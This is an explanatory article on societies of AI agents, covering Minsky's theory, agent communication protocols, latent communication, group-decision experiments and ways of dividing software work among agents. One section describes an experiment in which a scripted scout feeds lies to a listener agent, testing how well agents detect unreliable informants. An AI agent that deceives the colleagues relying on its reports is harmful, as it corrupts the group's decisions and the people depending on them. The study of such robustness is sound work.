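# Societies of minds: how groups of AI agents collaborate, communicate and compete to make things

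## What a society of minds is

A society of minds is a group of artificial intelligence (AI) agents that interact in an organised way and produce a joint result. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes, decides and acts to carry out a task. Most agents today run on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The members of a society may exchange messages, split up a job, argue over an answer or compete to have their work chosen. The result, or artefact, can be a text, an image, a film, a computer program, a proof or a design. Engineers mostly call such a group a multi-agent system. The name "society of minds" goes back to Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who held that a human mind is already a society, with members far too simple to count as minds themselves.

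Some researchers now expect AI to develop as a society of minds. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that machine intelligence will grow like a city, and that the old idea of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They point to agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results, and to Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a group of agents can do that one agent cannot.

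### Minsky's theory

The theory grew out of work on a robot that Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. It had cameras and a mechanical hand, and its task was to copy structures made of children's building blocks. Singh recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) that no single method was adequate even for that. The robot could rarely identify an object's shape from the picture alone and needed other knowledge, such as which objects were likely to be there. The working system consisted of hundreds of small programs. This ran against the common view in AI at the time. Allen Newell, another founder of the field, had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality". Minsky and Papert drafted a book on their alternative in the 1970s but abandoned it as immature. Minsky carried on alone and published *The Society of Mind* in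 1986.

In the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky sets out to show that one can build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents and requires that none of them be intelligent. A theory that relied on an intelligent agent would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that turned out to have a person hidden inside. So whenever an agent has to do something complicated, Minsky replaces it with a smaller society of agents that do simpler things.

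Minsky's running example is a child who makes a tower. In *The World of Blocks*, an early section of the book, the agent in charge is Builder. Making a tower is too much for one simple agent, so Builder calls on others, including Add, which puts one more block on top. Add can't do that alone either, so it activates Get and Put. At lower levels, See has to recognise a block whatever its colour or position, Find must avoid picking a block that is holding up the tower, and Move has to steer the arm without knocking over what already stands. From outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but inside there are only a few switches that turn one another on and off. Minsky explains that the skill lies in how the parts connect, not in any one of them.

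The parts can also work against each other. In *Conflict*, Minsky adds Wrecker, an agent for knocking things down. When Wrecker sees nothing to knock down, it gets Builder to build a tower. The two cooperate until the tower is tall enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. Minsky supposes that a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, has activated both of them, and that a prolonged conflict between them weakens it. Play-with-Blocks then loses its hold over rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, Play itself weakens, Eat or Sleep takes control, and the child leaves the tower to find food. Minsky named this the principle of non-compromise, and Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces his definition: if agents cannot settle an internal conflict soon, other agents take over and "dismiss" them.

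The agents in this account do not need to understand one another. Minsky argues in *Internal Communication* that meaning belongs only to systems large enough to have many meanings. Get and Put do what their wiring makes them do when Add turns them on. In *Communication Among Agents*, he writes that an agent as small as Get is too specialised to interpret a sentence about fetching an apple and putting it in a pail. Memory also works by switching, through the most common agent in the theory, the K-line, which turns back on a set of agents that was useful for an earlier problem. Singh puts the typical agent at about the scale of a subroutine, a small reusable piece of a program. He warns against taking the word "society" too literally because Minsky's agents, unlike people, are not general-purpose. He also notes that few people had tried to implement much of the theory.

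Minsky's agents were parts of one mind, whereas the members of today's societies are capable models that can usually read the whole task and attempt it alone. In Minsky's theory, the value of the group follows from its construction, because an agent such as Get can never build a tower by itself. With language models, the value of the group is an open question every time, because a single member might have done as well at lower cost. Members that process whole sentences can also correct or mislead one another, which agents as simple as switches cannot do.

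### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, each about a word or a piece of a word. By training on enormous amounts of text, it learns to assign a probability to every possible next token given all the tokens before it, written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) gives the example "I went to the", which might continue with "market" or "beach". The program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same input can lead to different outputs. The input is called the prompt. Since every probability depends on it, the prompt is also the main way to control the model. A model whose prompt begins with "You are a lawyer" will tend to continue differently from one whose prompt mentions a truck driver.

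On its own, a model only returns text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that developers wrap around the model. The harness composes the prompt, sends it to the model, reads the answer, carries out any action the answer calls for, such as a web search or running a program, and keeps records. It then repeats the cycle without a person having to step in.

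*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same loop mathematically. At each step t, the agent chooses an action based on its history so far, αₜ = π(hₜ), and the environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(αₜ). Both are added to the end of the history, which the agent uses to choose its next action. In the paper's example, the action is a search for the word "pandas", the observation is that the search found five files, and the model reads both before selecting its next tool. If the history becomes too long for the model to read at once, the harness cuts part of it, and the agent loses that information.

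Much of an agent is prompt and code, so the same model can power any number of agents. A developer who wants fifty critics can write fifty prompts and send them all to one model.

### Societies that use plain language

*Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied Minsky's phrase to language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author, had worked since about 1990 on groups of neural networks, the broad family of trained systems that includes language models. In those early groups, one network might choose actions while another predicted their results, and the connection between the two was fixed in advance. In 2015 Schmidhuber proposed a looser connection, in which one network would learn to query another by sending it sequences of numbers and interpreting the numbers that came back. The 2023 paper keeps this kind of exchange, but the members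 write to each other in a natural language such as English, often over several rounds. Zhuge and colleagues call such an exchange a mindstorm.

The main advantage of a shared human language is that members become interchangeable. If every member reads and writes English, a developer can add a model, or swap one for a much larger one, without redesigning the connections. People can also follow the exchange, and a human expert can join it in the same way as the models. Zhuge and colleagues saw another advantage. Over thousands of years, language has come to encode compactly what people consider important, so they expected a society that uses it to lean towards human ways of reasoning.

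These are good reasons, but there are drawbacks. Each model still converts the words into numbers to process them, as Zhuge and colleagues acknowledge, so a human reader sees what the members sent to each other but not how they arrived at it. Messages also lose information. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that an agent working alone keeps one continuous record in which every step has access to all the earlier ones, whereas a group has to compress what it knows into messages. How much this matters depends on the task, because a message can convey a vote in full much more easily than the state of a half-finished program.

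### Twenty-six artists and fifty critics

Zhuge and colleagues tried their idea on seven kinds of task, from answering questions about photographs to steering a simulated robot. The largest society made pictures. It turned a person's short request into a better prompt for an image generator such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, because the quality of images from generators of that period depended heavily on the prompt's wording.

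Suppose the request is for a picture of a steam engine. It goes to 26 artists, each a team of three copies of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo): a questioner, an answerer and a leader. The answerer's prompt assigns it a style with a line such as "You are a Cubism Artist". Other styles include impressionism, dada and several schools of photography. The questioner first asks what one should draw to show a steam engine, and the answerer replies. The questioner's next prompt contains the request, all the questions and answers so far, and an instruction to ask another question. After several rounds, the leader condenses the exchange into a few sentences describing in detail a steam engine as that artist would picture it.

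The 26 descriptions go to 50 critics. Each critic is a copy of ChatGPT with a profession in its prompt, such as dentist, librarian or truck driver, and it votes for the description it prefers. Zhuge and colleagues wanted the professions to produce diverse opinions, although their list includes doctor, accountant and architect twice each. Another copy of ChatGPT, the collector, receives all the proposals and votes and is instructed to describe only the proposal with the most votes. Its answer goes to the painter, DALL-E 2, which generates the image.

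Zhuge and colleagues count 128 language models and one image model, but the roles they describe add up to 129 language models: 78 in the artists, 50 critics and the collector. Their appendix also gives 129. The slip is harmless, and the size of the group is less striking than the similarity of its members. Apart from the image model, they are all the same model with different instructions.

Some features of the design are odd. The critics vote on words, no member of the society ever looks at the picture, and the artists get no feedback on it for a second attempt. In another of Zhuge and colleagues' societies, which makes three-dimensional models, three image-reading critics describe the object from different sides and a leader revises the prompt, though the researchers saw no improvement beyond two iterations. The collector that counts the artists' votes is also a language model, although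 ordinary code counts without error and Zhuge and colleagues used a simple script to count votes on questions about photographs. There are so many candidates that three votes out of fifty can be enough to win outright, so a small miscount could change the picture.

Zhuge and colleagues thought the society's images tended to be more artistic than those DALL-E 2 made from the original request, and their examples suggest where some of the gain came from. One of the three-member teams, working by itself, received the request "Historical event in 1760s in England", which gave the image generator little detail to work with. Through questions and answers, the team turned it into a crowded factory scene with King George III in it. But the evaluation was qualitative, and the researchers themselves called it preliminary. It also compared the society's prompt only with the original request. A comparison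 with one copy of ChatGPT, asked once to write a fuller prompt, would have been more informative, because a single model can also add details like these. The experiment therefore shows that such a society can run from start to finish, but not whether the task needed 129 language models. In later controlled comparisons, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that groups did much better than a single agent on some tasks and much worse on others.

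### The four parts of a society

Those comparisons required a definition that fits very different societies. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe any agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is a set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is a communication topology and Ω is an orchestration policy.

The picture-making society shows what each of them covers. The set A contains the questioners, answerers, leaders, critics, collector and painter. The environment is whatever the agents act on and observe. Here it is little more than the request and the text written so far; for a group that writes software, it would include the files and the results of running them. The topology is who can send information to whom. Questioner and answerer write to each other, leaders send to critics, critics to the collector, and the collector to the painter. The cubist never reads the futurist's proposal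 while writing its own, and no critic learns how another has voted. The orchestration policy is the set of rules for how to combine the outputs, whether some agent can overrule the others, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when the work stops.

The definition makes it possible to change one part of a society and keep the rest fixed. If a single leader chooses among the 26 descriptions, the society changes from what Zhuge and colleagues call a democracy to what they call a monarchy, but the artists stay the same. If the artists read each other's drafts, the topology changes but the voting rule does not. Without such separation, a researcher can learn little about the effect of organisation by comparing two societies that also have different prompts, tools and budgets. The parts can also change during a task. For example, A grows when an agent starts copies of itself,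 as Evans and colleagues describe.

If A has only one member, the system is a single agent, however elaborate its reasoning. Some single agents still resemble a society, arguably one closer to Minsky's idea than anything above. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They found something like a debate in that text among several perspectives, with distinct personalities and areas of expertise. According to Evans and colleagues, nobody had trained the models to do this, and rewarding correct answers was enough to produce it. Such a model is still one agent under Kim, Gu and colleagues' definition, because a single model makes every decision within a single loop. This complicates comparisons between one agent and many, since a single agent may already get some of the benefits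 of debate.

### What the members do together

Agents in a society interact in four main ways, and the artists and critics provide a small example of each. The simplest is exchange, in which one agent passes information to another, as when the answerer replies to a question. Kim, Gu and colleagues distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of what the agents do. In some societies, an agent called an orchestrator directs the others, splitting the task and collecting the results. In others, the agents use the same discussion to share information and decide where the work goes next.

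When agents divide work, they take different parts of the task. Within each artist, questioning, answering and summarising are separate jobs done in a fixed order, so dividing them saves no time, whereas the 26 artists can all work at once. Minsky's Builder had to divide its work, but a developer can choose whether to split a task among language models, and may split it badly.

A joint decision turns several opinions into one result. The critics vote, each judging alone. The members of a society can also read one another's answers and revise their own before settling on a result, or they can let one agent decide after hearing from the others.

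Competition sets agents, or the things they make, against each other for something they can't all have. The 26 descriptions compete to be the one given to the painter. This contest is mild because a losing artist bears no consequences and never receives the result. Zhuge and colleagues also sketched a harsher "economy of minds", in which agents pay one another for services and those that go bankrupt disappear from the society.

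## How agents pass information to one another

For one agent to inform another, the harness has to transfer something from the first agent's records to the second agent's input. The information can be a direct message, a structured document, an entry on a shared board or the numbers inside the model. The channel determines who sees the information, and every channel loses some of it.

### Direct messages and documents

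A direct message is text that one agent writes and the harness adds to another agent's prompt. No other member sees it unless the harness sends copies. In the picture-making society, a critic receives an artist's finished description but none of the questions and answers that led to it. This hardly matters for a picture, but it matters more when the sender has spent an hour searching files. Its message will probably leave out the searches that found nothing, its doubts about a result and where each fact came from, and the receiver may not know to ask about them.

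Developers can reduce such omissions by giving the message a fixed form. In pipelines that write software, for example, one agent may hand the next a list of requirements or a design. Ordinary code can check the document for missing fields before the next agent starts, and people can consult it later. But agents tend to leave out information that the form has no field for, such as a suspicion that two requirements contradict each other.

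### Connecting agents from different makers

Fixed forms are most useful between agents whose developers have never met. The best-known standard is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) reduces it to four objects: a card, a message, a task and an artifact. The card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that lists an agent's skills and explains how to reach it and log in. A client agent reads the card and sends a message, such as a request for a driving route that avoids tolls. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task, which has its own number and a status such as "working", "input required" or "completed". The artifact is whatever the task produces.

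The client never sees the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets a company offer an agent without revealing how it works, but the client gets the agent's conclusions without seeing how it reached them. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) notes that agents also have to reconstruct the context at every boundary, because A2A's messages are minimal and self-contained.

Engineers at the data company Eon used the A2A protocol to connect an assistant to specialist agents. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking a question. Teams at Eon can define "active customer" differently, so an agent that doesn't know who is asking may use the wrong definition. Answers such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" also came without enough information about their origin for a second person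 to check them. The engineers put the user's identity into an existing field and wrote an extension to carry the origin of the data. They would still choose A2A, mainly because it lets a customer connect an agent that Eon's engineers have never seen.

A related protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and data. With MCP, Eon's assistant gets rows from a database and has to interpret them itself, whereas with A2A it gets an answer from an agent that has already interpreted them. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) contrasts A2A's point-to-point exchanges with two rival designs for communication between agents: ANP, in which agents find one another without a central authority, and BCS, in which a central service coordinates them.

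By late 2026, A2A was well established as a specification. IBM's competing protocol had merged into it in August 2025, and the first stable version appeared in March 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the foundation's backers. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), the stable version in November was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was close to release.

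Many organisations support A2A, but agents seem to use it little so far. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it had more than 150 supporting organisations (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026), and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps. But Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 valid public agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. Their count leaves out agents that companies list only in private registries, but it fits the impression of one developer, Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, that usage remains low and that advanced multi-agent work still takes place on a single machine.

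### Shared boards

An agent that posts information on a shared board does not have to choose a recipient, as it would with a direct message, because any agent that needs the information can read it. The classic example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Neither the sounds nor the grammar of recorded speech is enough to determine what someone said, so Hearsay-II divided the problem among separate programs called knowledge sources, each with one kind of expertise. These programs all read from and wrote to a common data structure, the blackboard, rather than calling one another. The blackboard had levels for stretches of sound, syllables, words and phrases.

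One knowledge source might post a guess that a stretch of sound was a particular syllable, with a rating of the guess's credibility. That guess could trigger a second source, which posted words containing the syllable. A third could use grammar to propose the next word, and others would then compare it with the sound. Links connected each guess to the guesses that supported it. Because one new entry could trigger many knowledge sources at once, a scheduler chose which to run next. The researchers could add a knowledge source without changing the others, as long as it used the blackboard's format.

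Today's boards are forums, file stores and code repositories, and the entries are mostly prose or code. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looking for security flaws in software shared a forum. Every member can read such a board, including one that joins late. But the writer of a post doesn't know who will read it or what that reader already knows. Agents can miss a useful post among hundreds of others, and a false or harmful post can reach the whole society.

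A message board reduces writing more than reading. If ten agents each post once, they write ten posts, but if each agent reads the other nine, that makes 90 readings. Agents can read less only by skipping posts, at the risk of missing something.

### Exchanging internal states

All these channels carry text, which records only a small part of what a model computes. For every token it reads or writes, the model produces long lists of numbers at each of its layers. Some, called activations, pass from one layer to the next. Others are stored in the key-value cache so that the model does not have to process earlier tokens again. When an agent sends text, the receiver has to compute its own numbers from the words. Some researchers therefore let agents exchange the numbers directly, which they call latent communication.

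*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which only the last agent writes text. Each earlier agent feeds its final layer's output back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, instead of turning it into a word. The next agent receives that agent's whole key-value cache, places it before its own and continues. Across nine sets of test questions, the system was up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives, used 70.8 to 83.7% fewer output tokens than groups that wrote to each other, and ran about four times as fast. The gains in accuracy were uneven, and on one set of easy science questions, agents built on an 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower this way (98.8%) than with text (99.1%).

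Zou and colleagues also calculated how much text would be needed to hold as much information as the numbers. If each internal step consists of d numbers and the model's vocabulary has V tokens, then under their assumptions m steps can hold as much as roughly d·m/log V tokens of text. For the smallest of their three example models, one step could hold as much as about 236 tokens. The calculation measures the channel's capacity and does not show that the receiver uses it.

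Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested the same system by swapping its messages, so that a receiver working on one mathematics problem got the internal states the sender had produced for another. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the correct message raised accuracy on a set of harder problems by 15 percentage points, and the wrong one still raised it by 8.33. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on the sender's work on the problem. On easier problems, the wrong message lowered accuracy by 6.17 points and the correct one lowered it by 1, so the correct content recovered 5.17 points. These results considerably weaken the case for the method, because part of the apparent benefit of communication may come from extra computation.

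One model can transfer a specific fact to another, depending on how the receiver takes in the numbers. In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave one copy of a small 2024 model a passage and another copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of questions correctly by itself and 66.5% when it could read the full passage. Replacing part of its cache with very similar entries that it had produced elsewhere reduced the score to zero. When it kept its own cache and read the first copy's alongside, with the help of a small trained adapter, it did as well as with the full passage. Sharing between models from different families failed in every version that Deng and colleagues tried. However, *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports success between different models with a specially trained interface. The interface beat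 text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and newer models when the receiver had not seen the sender's material.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes the messages as lists of numbers that people need special tools to interpret, and recommends natural language where humans have to supervise. Text also keeps the members interchangeable. According to Deng and colleagues, every deployed society of language models communicates in text.

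### Counting the messages

The number of messages a group of agents sends depends heavily on its topology, meaning which agents write to which. If each of n agents writes to every other agent once per round, the group sends n(n − 1) messages, or 90 for ten agents. If one agent serves as a hub, and each of the others sends it a report and receives a reply, the total is 2(n − 1), or 18 for ten agents. With fifty agents, the totals are 2,450 and 98.

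Kim, Gu and colleagues call the first arrangement decentralised and the second centralised. In their independent arrangement, the members don't send each other anything, and the system only combines their outputs. Their hybrid has a hub and some direct links between members. If three pairs among the nine also write to each other, the total rises from 18 to 24.

A hub reduces the number of messages but adds a second stage at which information can be lost. A fact known to one member reaches the others only if that member reports it and the hub then includes it in its replies. The hub also has to read nine reports, and it may leave out a detail that it judges irrelevant but another member badly needs.

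Agents normally reread what came before, so the amount they read grows faster than the number of messages. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of a model take turns for three rounds, with each copy reading the entire conversation so far. Two agents take six turns and read 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 earlier messages. Eight agents take 24 turns and read 276, so four times as many agents do about eighteen times as much reading.

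Li and colleagues suspected that larger groups might do worse because their models had trouble with long texts, so they padded the conversations with neutral filler to make them all the same length. On abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 60.78% with two agents to 72.55% with four, then fell to 64.71% with eight. They concluded that coordination itself caused the decline. The evidence is thin, because each figure comes from 17 questions asked three times, and the drop is only four answers out of 51. The models also date from 2024, but Kim, Gu and colleagues tested newer ones and found signs that coordination hurts performance, particularly in tasks that require many tools.

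### Why agents have to compress

Suppose ten agents have each read 50,000 tokens of different documents. If each sent everything it had read to all the others, every agent would have to read another 450,000 tokens, and the group would read another 4.5 million in total. That is nine times as much as it originally read, so dividing the reading would have had little point. If each agent sent a 500-token summary instead, the group would read only 45,000 extra tokens, but each summary would leave out 99% of the material.

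This is efficient if the sender can identify which 1% the others need. Often it can't, because a detail may matter only in combination with something in another agent's documents. For example, a bank statement may look routine until someone compares it with a contract another agent has read. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the drawback of working through such compressed messages a "coordination tax".

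People face the same problem, but they can often act on a brief instruction because they share years of experience with their colleagues. Anthropic points out that for agents, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it, so an orchestrator may use as many tokens explaining a small job as doing it.

### When the decisive facts are separate

Even a fact short enough to fit easily in a message may fail to influence a group. Anthropic tested this with a hidden-profile task, which psychologists have long used to study human groups. In such a task, four agents might have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of the first candidate, and each knows a different point in favour of the second. Each agent sees three points against one and leans towards the first candidate. Together, though, they know four points in favour of the second, who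 is the better choice.

Anthropic's groups of four agents faced this kind of problem in scenarios about hiring, investing and buying property. The facts that all four had supported the wrong option, and the facts that should have decided the matter were spread among individual members. The agents discussed the choice and then voted, and a group succeeded if a majority chose the better option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models succeeded in 17 to 36% of episodes, which is worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

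The models could solve the problem once the facts were in one place, so the failure arose between the agents, though the success rates do not show at what point. An agent may not have mentioned its fact because it did not recognise its importance, or it may have mentioned the fact and been ignored. Anthropic notes that both happen in human groups. An orchestrator could require every agent to list its facts before any of them states a preference. That would help bring out unmentioned facts, but it would not stop the other agents from ignoring them.

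A single agent cannot always replace the group. When the facts belong to different companies, or are too long to fit in one agent's input, no agent can have all of them. The single agent's figure of nearly 100% can then be used to measure how much the group loses in communication.

### When an informant lies

A second experiment tested the opposite danger. A listener agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not observe. It relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than language models, to report on overlapping parts of the world. One scout told lies that affected the decisions, at a rate the experimenters had fixed. The experimenters did not warn the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but it could find out because a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

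Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple strategies: trusting every report equally, and dropping the liar as soon as contradictions with two other scouts exposed it. Newer models generally came closer to the second. In the route-finding version, the share of correct decisions stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 as the scout lied more often, but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. Since the scouts followed a script, the experiment measures only how a listener judges its sources and does not cover a liar that adapts when the listener becomes suspicious.

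Agents that trust lone reports more readily are less likely to ignore a colleague who is right, but more likely to believe one who is lying. If an agent follows a lone report against the apparent majority with probability t, and a share q of such reports are true, then in a choice between two options it is right with probability tq + (1 − t)(1 − q). If half of the lone reports are true, the agent is right half the time whatever the value of t. If most are true, the agent does best to follow them all, including every lie.

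To do better, the agent has to trust some reports more than others. For example, because the scouts' observations overlap, it can trust a claim that two other scouts contradict less than a claim about something no other scout has seen. This rule would catch the lying scout and still let the agent use the decisive private facts in the hidden-profile task. It would not catch an agent that lies only about things the others cannot check.

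Reputation can help a listener judge lone reports. Suppose two agents make equally many lone reports, and the first is right 95% of the time and the second 40%. A listener that believes both agents is right 67.5% of the time, and one that rejects both is right 32.5% of the time. A listener that knows their records can believe the first and reject the second, and be right 77.5% of the time. Anthropic observes that agents currently lack this protection because they start with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. People also rely on procedures, such as those in courts and peer review, that can protect a lone witness and still question one with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic reports no tests of these remedies among agents.

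Agents would need lasting identities to build reputations. This is harder to arrange for agents than for people, because a developer can copy or repurpose an agent at any time. A2A's cards can carry a digital signature, which helps establish who published them. But Guirao Aguilera and colleagues emphasise that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims about what the agent can do.

Source records let an agent check the claim itself. If an agent attaches the document or database query it took a fact from, another agent can look it up, even if the sender has no reputation. Hearsay-II's links between guesses did something similar, and Eon's extension does it for business data. An agent that checked every source would have to read everything its colleagues had read, so it makes sense to check only the few claims that would change the decision.

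## Dividing the work among agents

When several agents make one thing, someone has to divide the job, assign the parts, check the results and combine them. A developer can set this procedure in advance, leave it to an orchestrator, or let the agents doing the work arrange it among themselves.

The possible speedup depends on how much of the job can run in parallel. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in order, n agents can finish at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With s = 0.1, sixteen agents are at most 6.4 times as fast as one, and a thousand are less than ten times as fast. Real groups do worse, because the formula assumes that nobody spends time explaining the pieces or joining them.

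### Fixed roles in a pipeline

Two open-source systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, copied the departments of a software company. In MetaGPT, a product manager turns the user's request into a list of requirements, an architect designs the program, a project manager breaks the design into coding tasks, an engineer writes the code and a tester checks it. Each agent hands on a document in a set format. ChatDev has similar roles, including a chief executive and a programmer, but its agents talk in pairs. One agent gives instructions and the other carries them out until they agree that their stage of the work is finished. Both systems made small programs such as simple games. Their developers reported that each program cost about a dollar with MetaGPT and under a dollar with ChatDev, which took less than seven minutes.

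Neither system needed a way to stop two agents from doing the same work, because each stage had its own job and waited for the one before it to finish. Extra agents saved no time because the stages ran in a fixed order. A misunderstanding in the requirements could also carry through to the design, the code and the tests.

Cemri and Pan (2025) found in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that ChatDev, running on a 2024 model, correctly completed only 25% of a set of small programming tasks. In one case it approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. Clearer role descriptions raised the success rate to 34.4%, and an added check against the user's original goal raised it to 40.6%. A single agent can now write programs of this size, and developers use groups mainly for jobs that would take one agent too long.

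### An orchestrator and its subagents

A pipeline suits work whose stages are known beforehand, but in research, what to look up next depends on what the last search found. An orchestrator can divide the task while it is under way. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests this ability, describes a new subagent by four things the orchestrator chooses: its role, its model, its tools, and a local context, which is the prompt for its part of the task.

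Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial example from June 2025. When a user asks a question, a lead agent works out a plan. It saves the plan to a separate memory, because the harness cuts the agent's own record once it exceeds 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, which search in parallel and report what they find. The lead agent combines their findings and starts more subagents or stops. Finally, a citation agent matches each claim in the finished report with its source in the documents.

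The lead agent keeps subagents from duplicating work by describing their tasks precisely. At first, Anthropic's developers let it send short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The developers now have the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits.

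Early versions also created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. The models were bad at judging how much effort a question needed, so the developers added rules to the prompt: one agent making three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

With Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. It did particularly well on questions that split easily, such as a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. But in Anthropic's data, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of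 the system's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, and only a comparison at equal token use can settle this.

The system had other weaknesses. The lead agent waited for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything. It also could not redirect a subagent that had gone the wrong way. The subagents could not share findings directly, so anything one found that another needed had to go through the lead agent. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, important details are often lost after several such transfers.

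### Equals with a shared code repository

Programmers' shared board is the repository, which holds a program's files and their past versions. An agent copies the files, changes its copy and submits the change, called a commit. If others have changed the repository in the meantime, Git, the most common software for this, refuses the commit until the agent merges their changes with its own.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked this way in early 2026. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can carry out, and Carlini wanted one that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents had no orchestrator and could not message each other. When an agent finished a task, a new session started with an empty memory, read the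 progress notes in the repository and usually took up the next most obvious problem.

Before starting a task, an agent claimed it by adding a small text file, which Carlini calls a lock, to a shared folder. The file had a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. An agent deleted its file after merging its work.

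The locks worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. They did not help with the Linux kernel, which was one enormous test. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini had to devise a better way to divide the problem. His new test used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files from the agents' compiler, and further tests could narrow it down. Each agent had a different selection of files, so they found different bugs and could make progress again.

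Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a compiler of 100,000 lines that can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

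The agents' compiler also has considerable defects. It has to call GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its own tools for assembling and linking programs were still unreliable. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with none. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not fully fix this.

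Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tried a similar arrangement and abandoned it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how equal agents chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file, which each agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor then replaced the lock with a rule that an agent could write to the file only if it hadn't changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

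Carlini's sixteen equal agents probably did better for two reasons. Each task had its own lock, so an agent that failed to claim one could move on to another at once. The agents also had a large collection of tests, which gave them a list of things to do and kept the hard ones from being overlooked.

Cursor replaced its group of equal agents with a hierarchy. Lin describes the final version in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A root planner manages the whole project and writes tasks but does no coding. It can give part of the project to a subplanner, which can delegate in the same way. Each worker takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the files, and sends back a report of what it did, including any uncertainties and departures from the plan. Workers have no information about the rest of the project.

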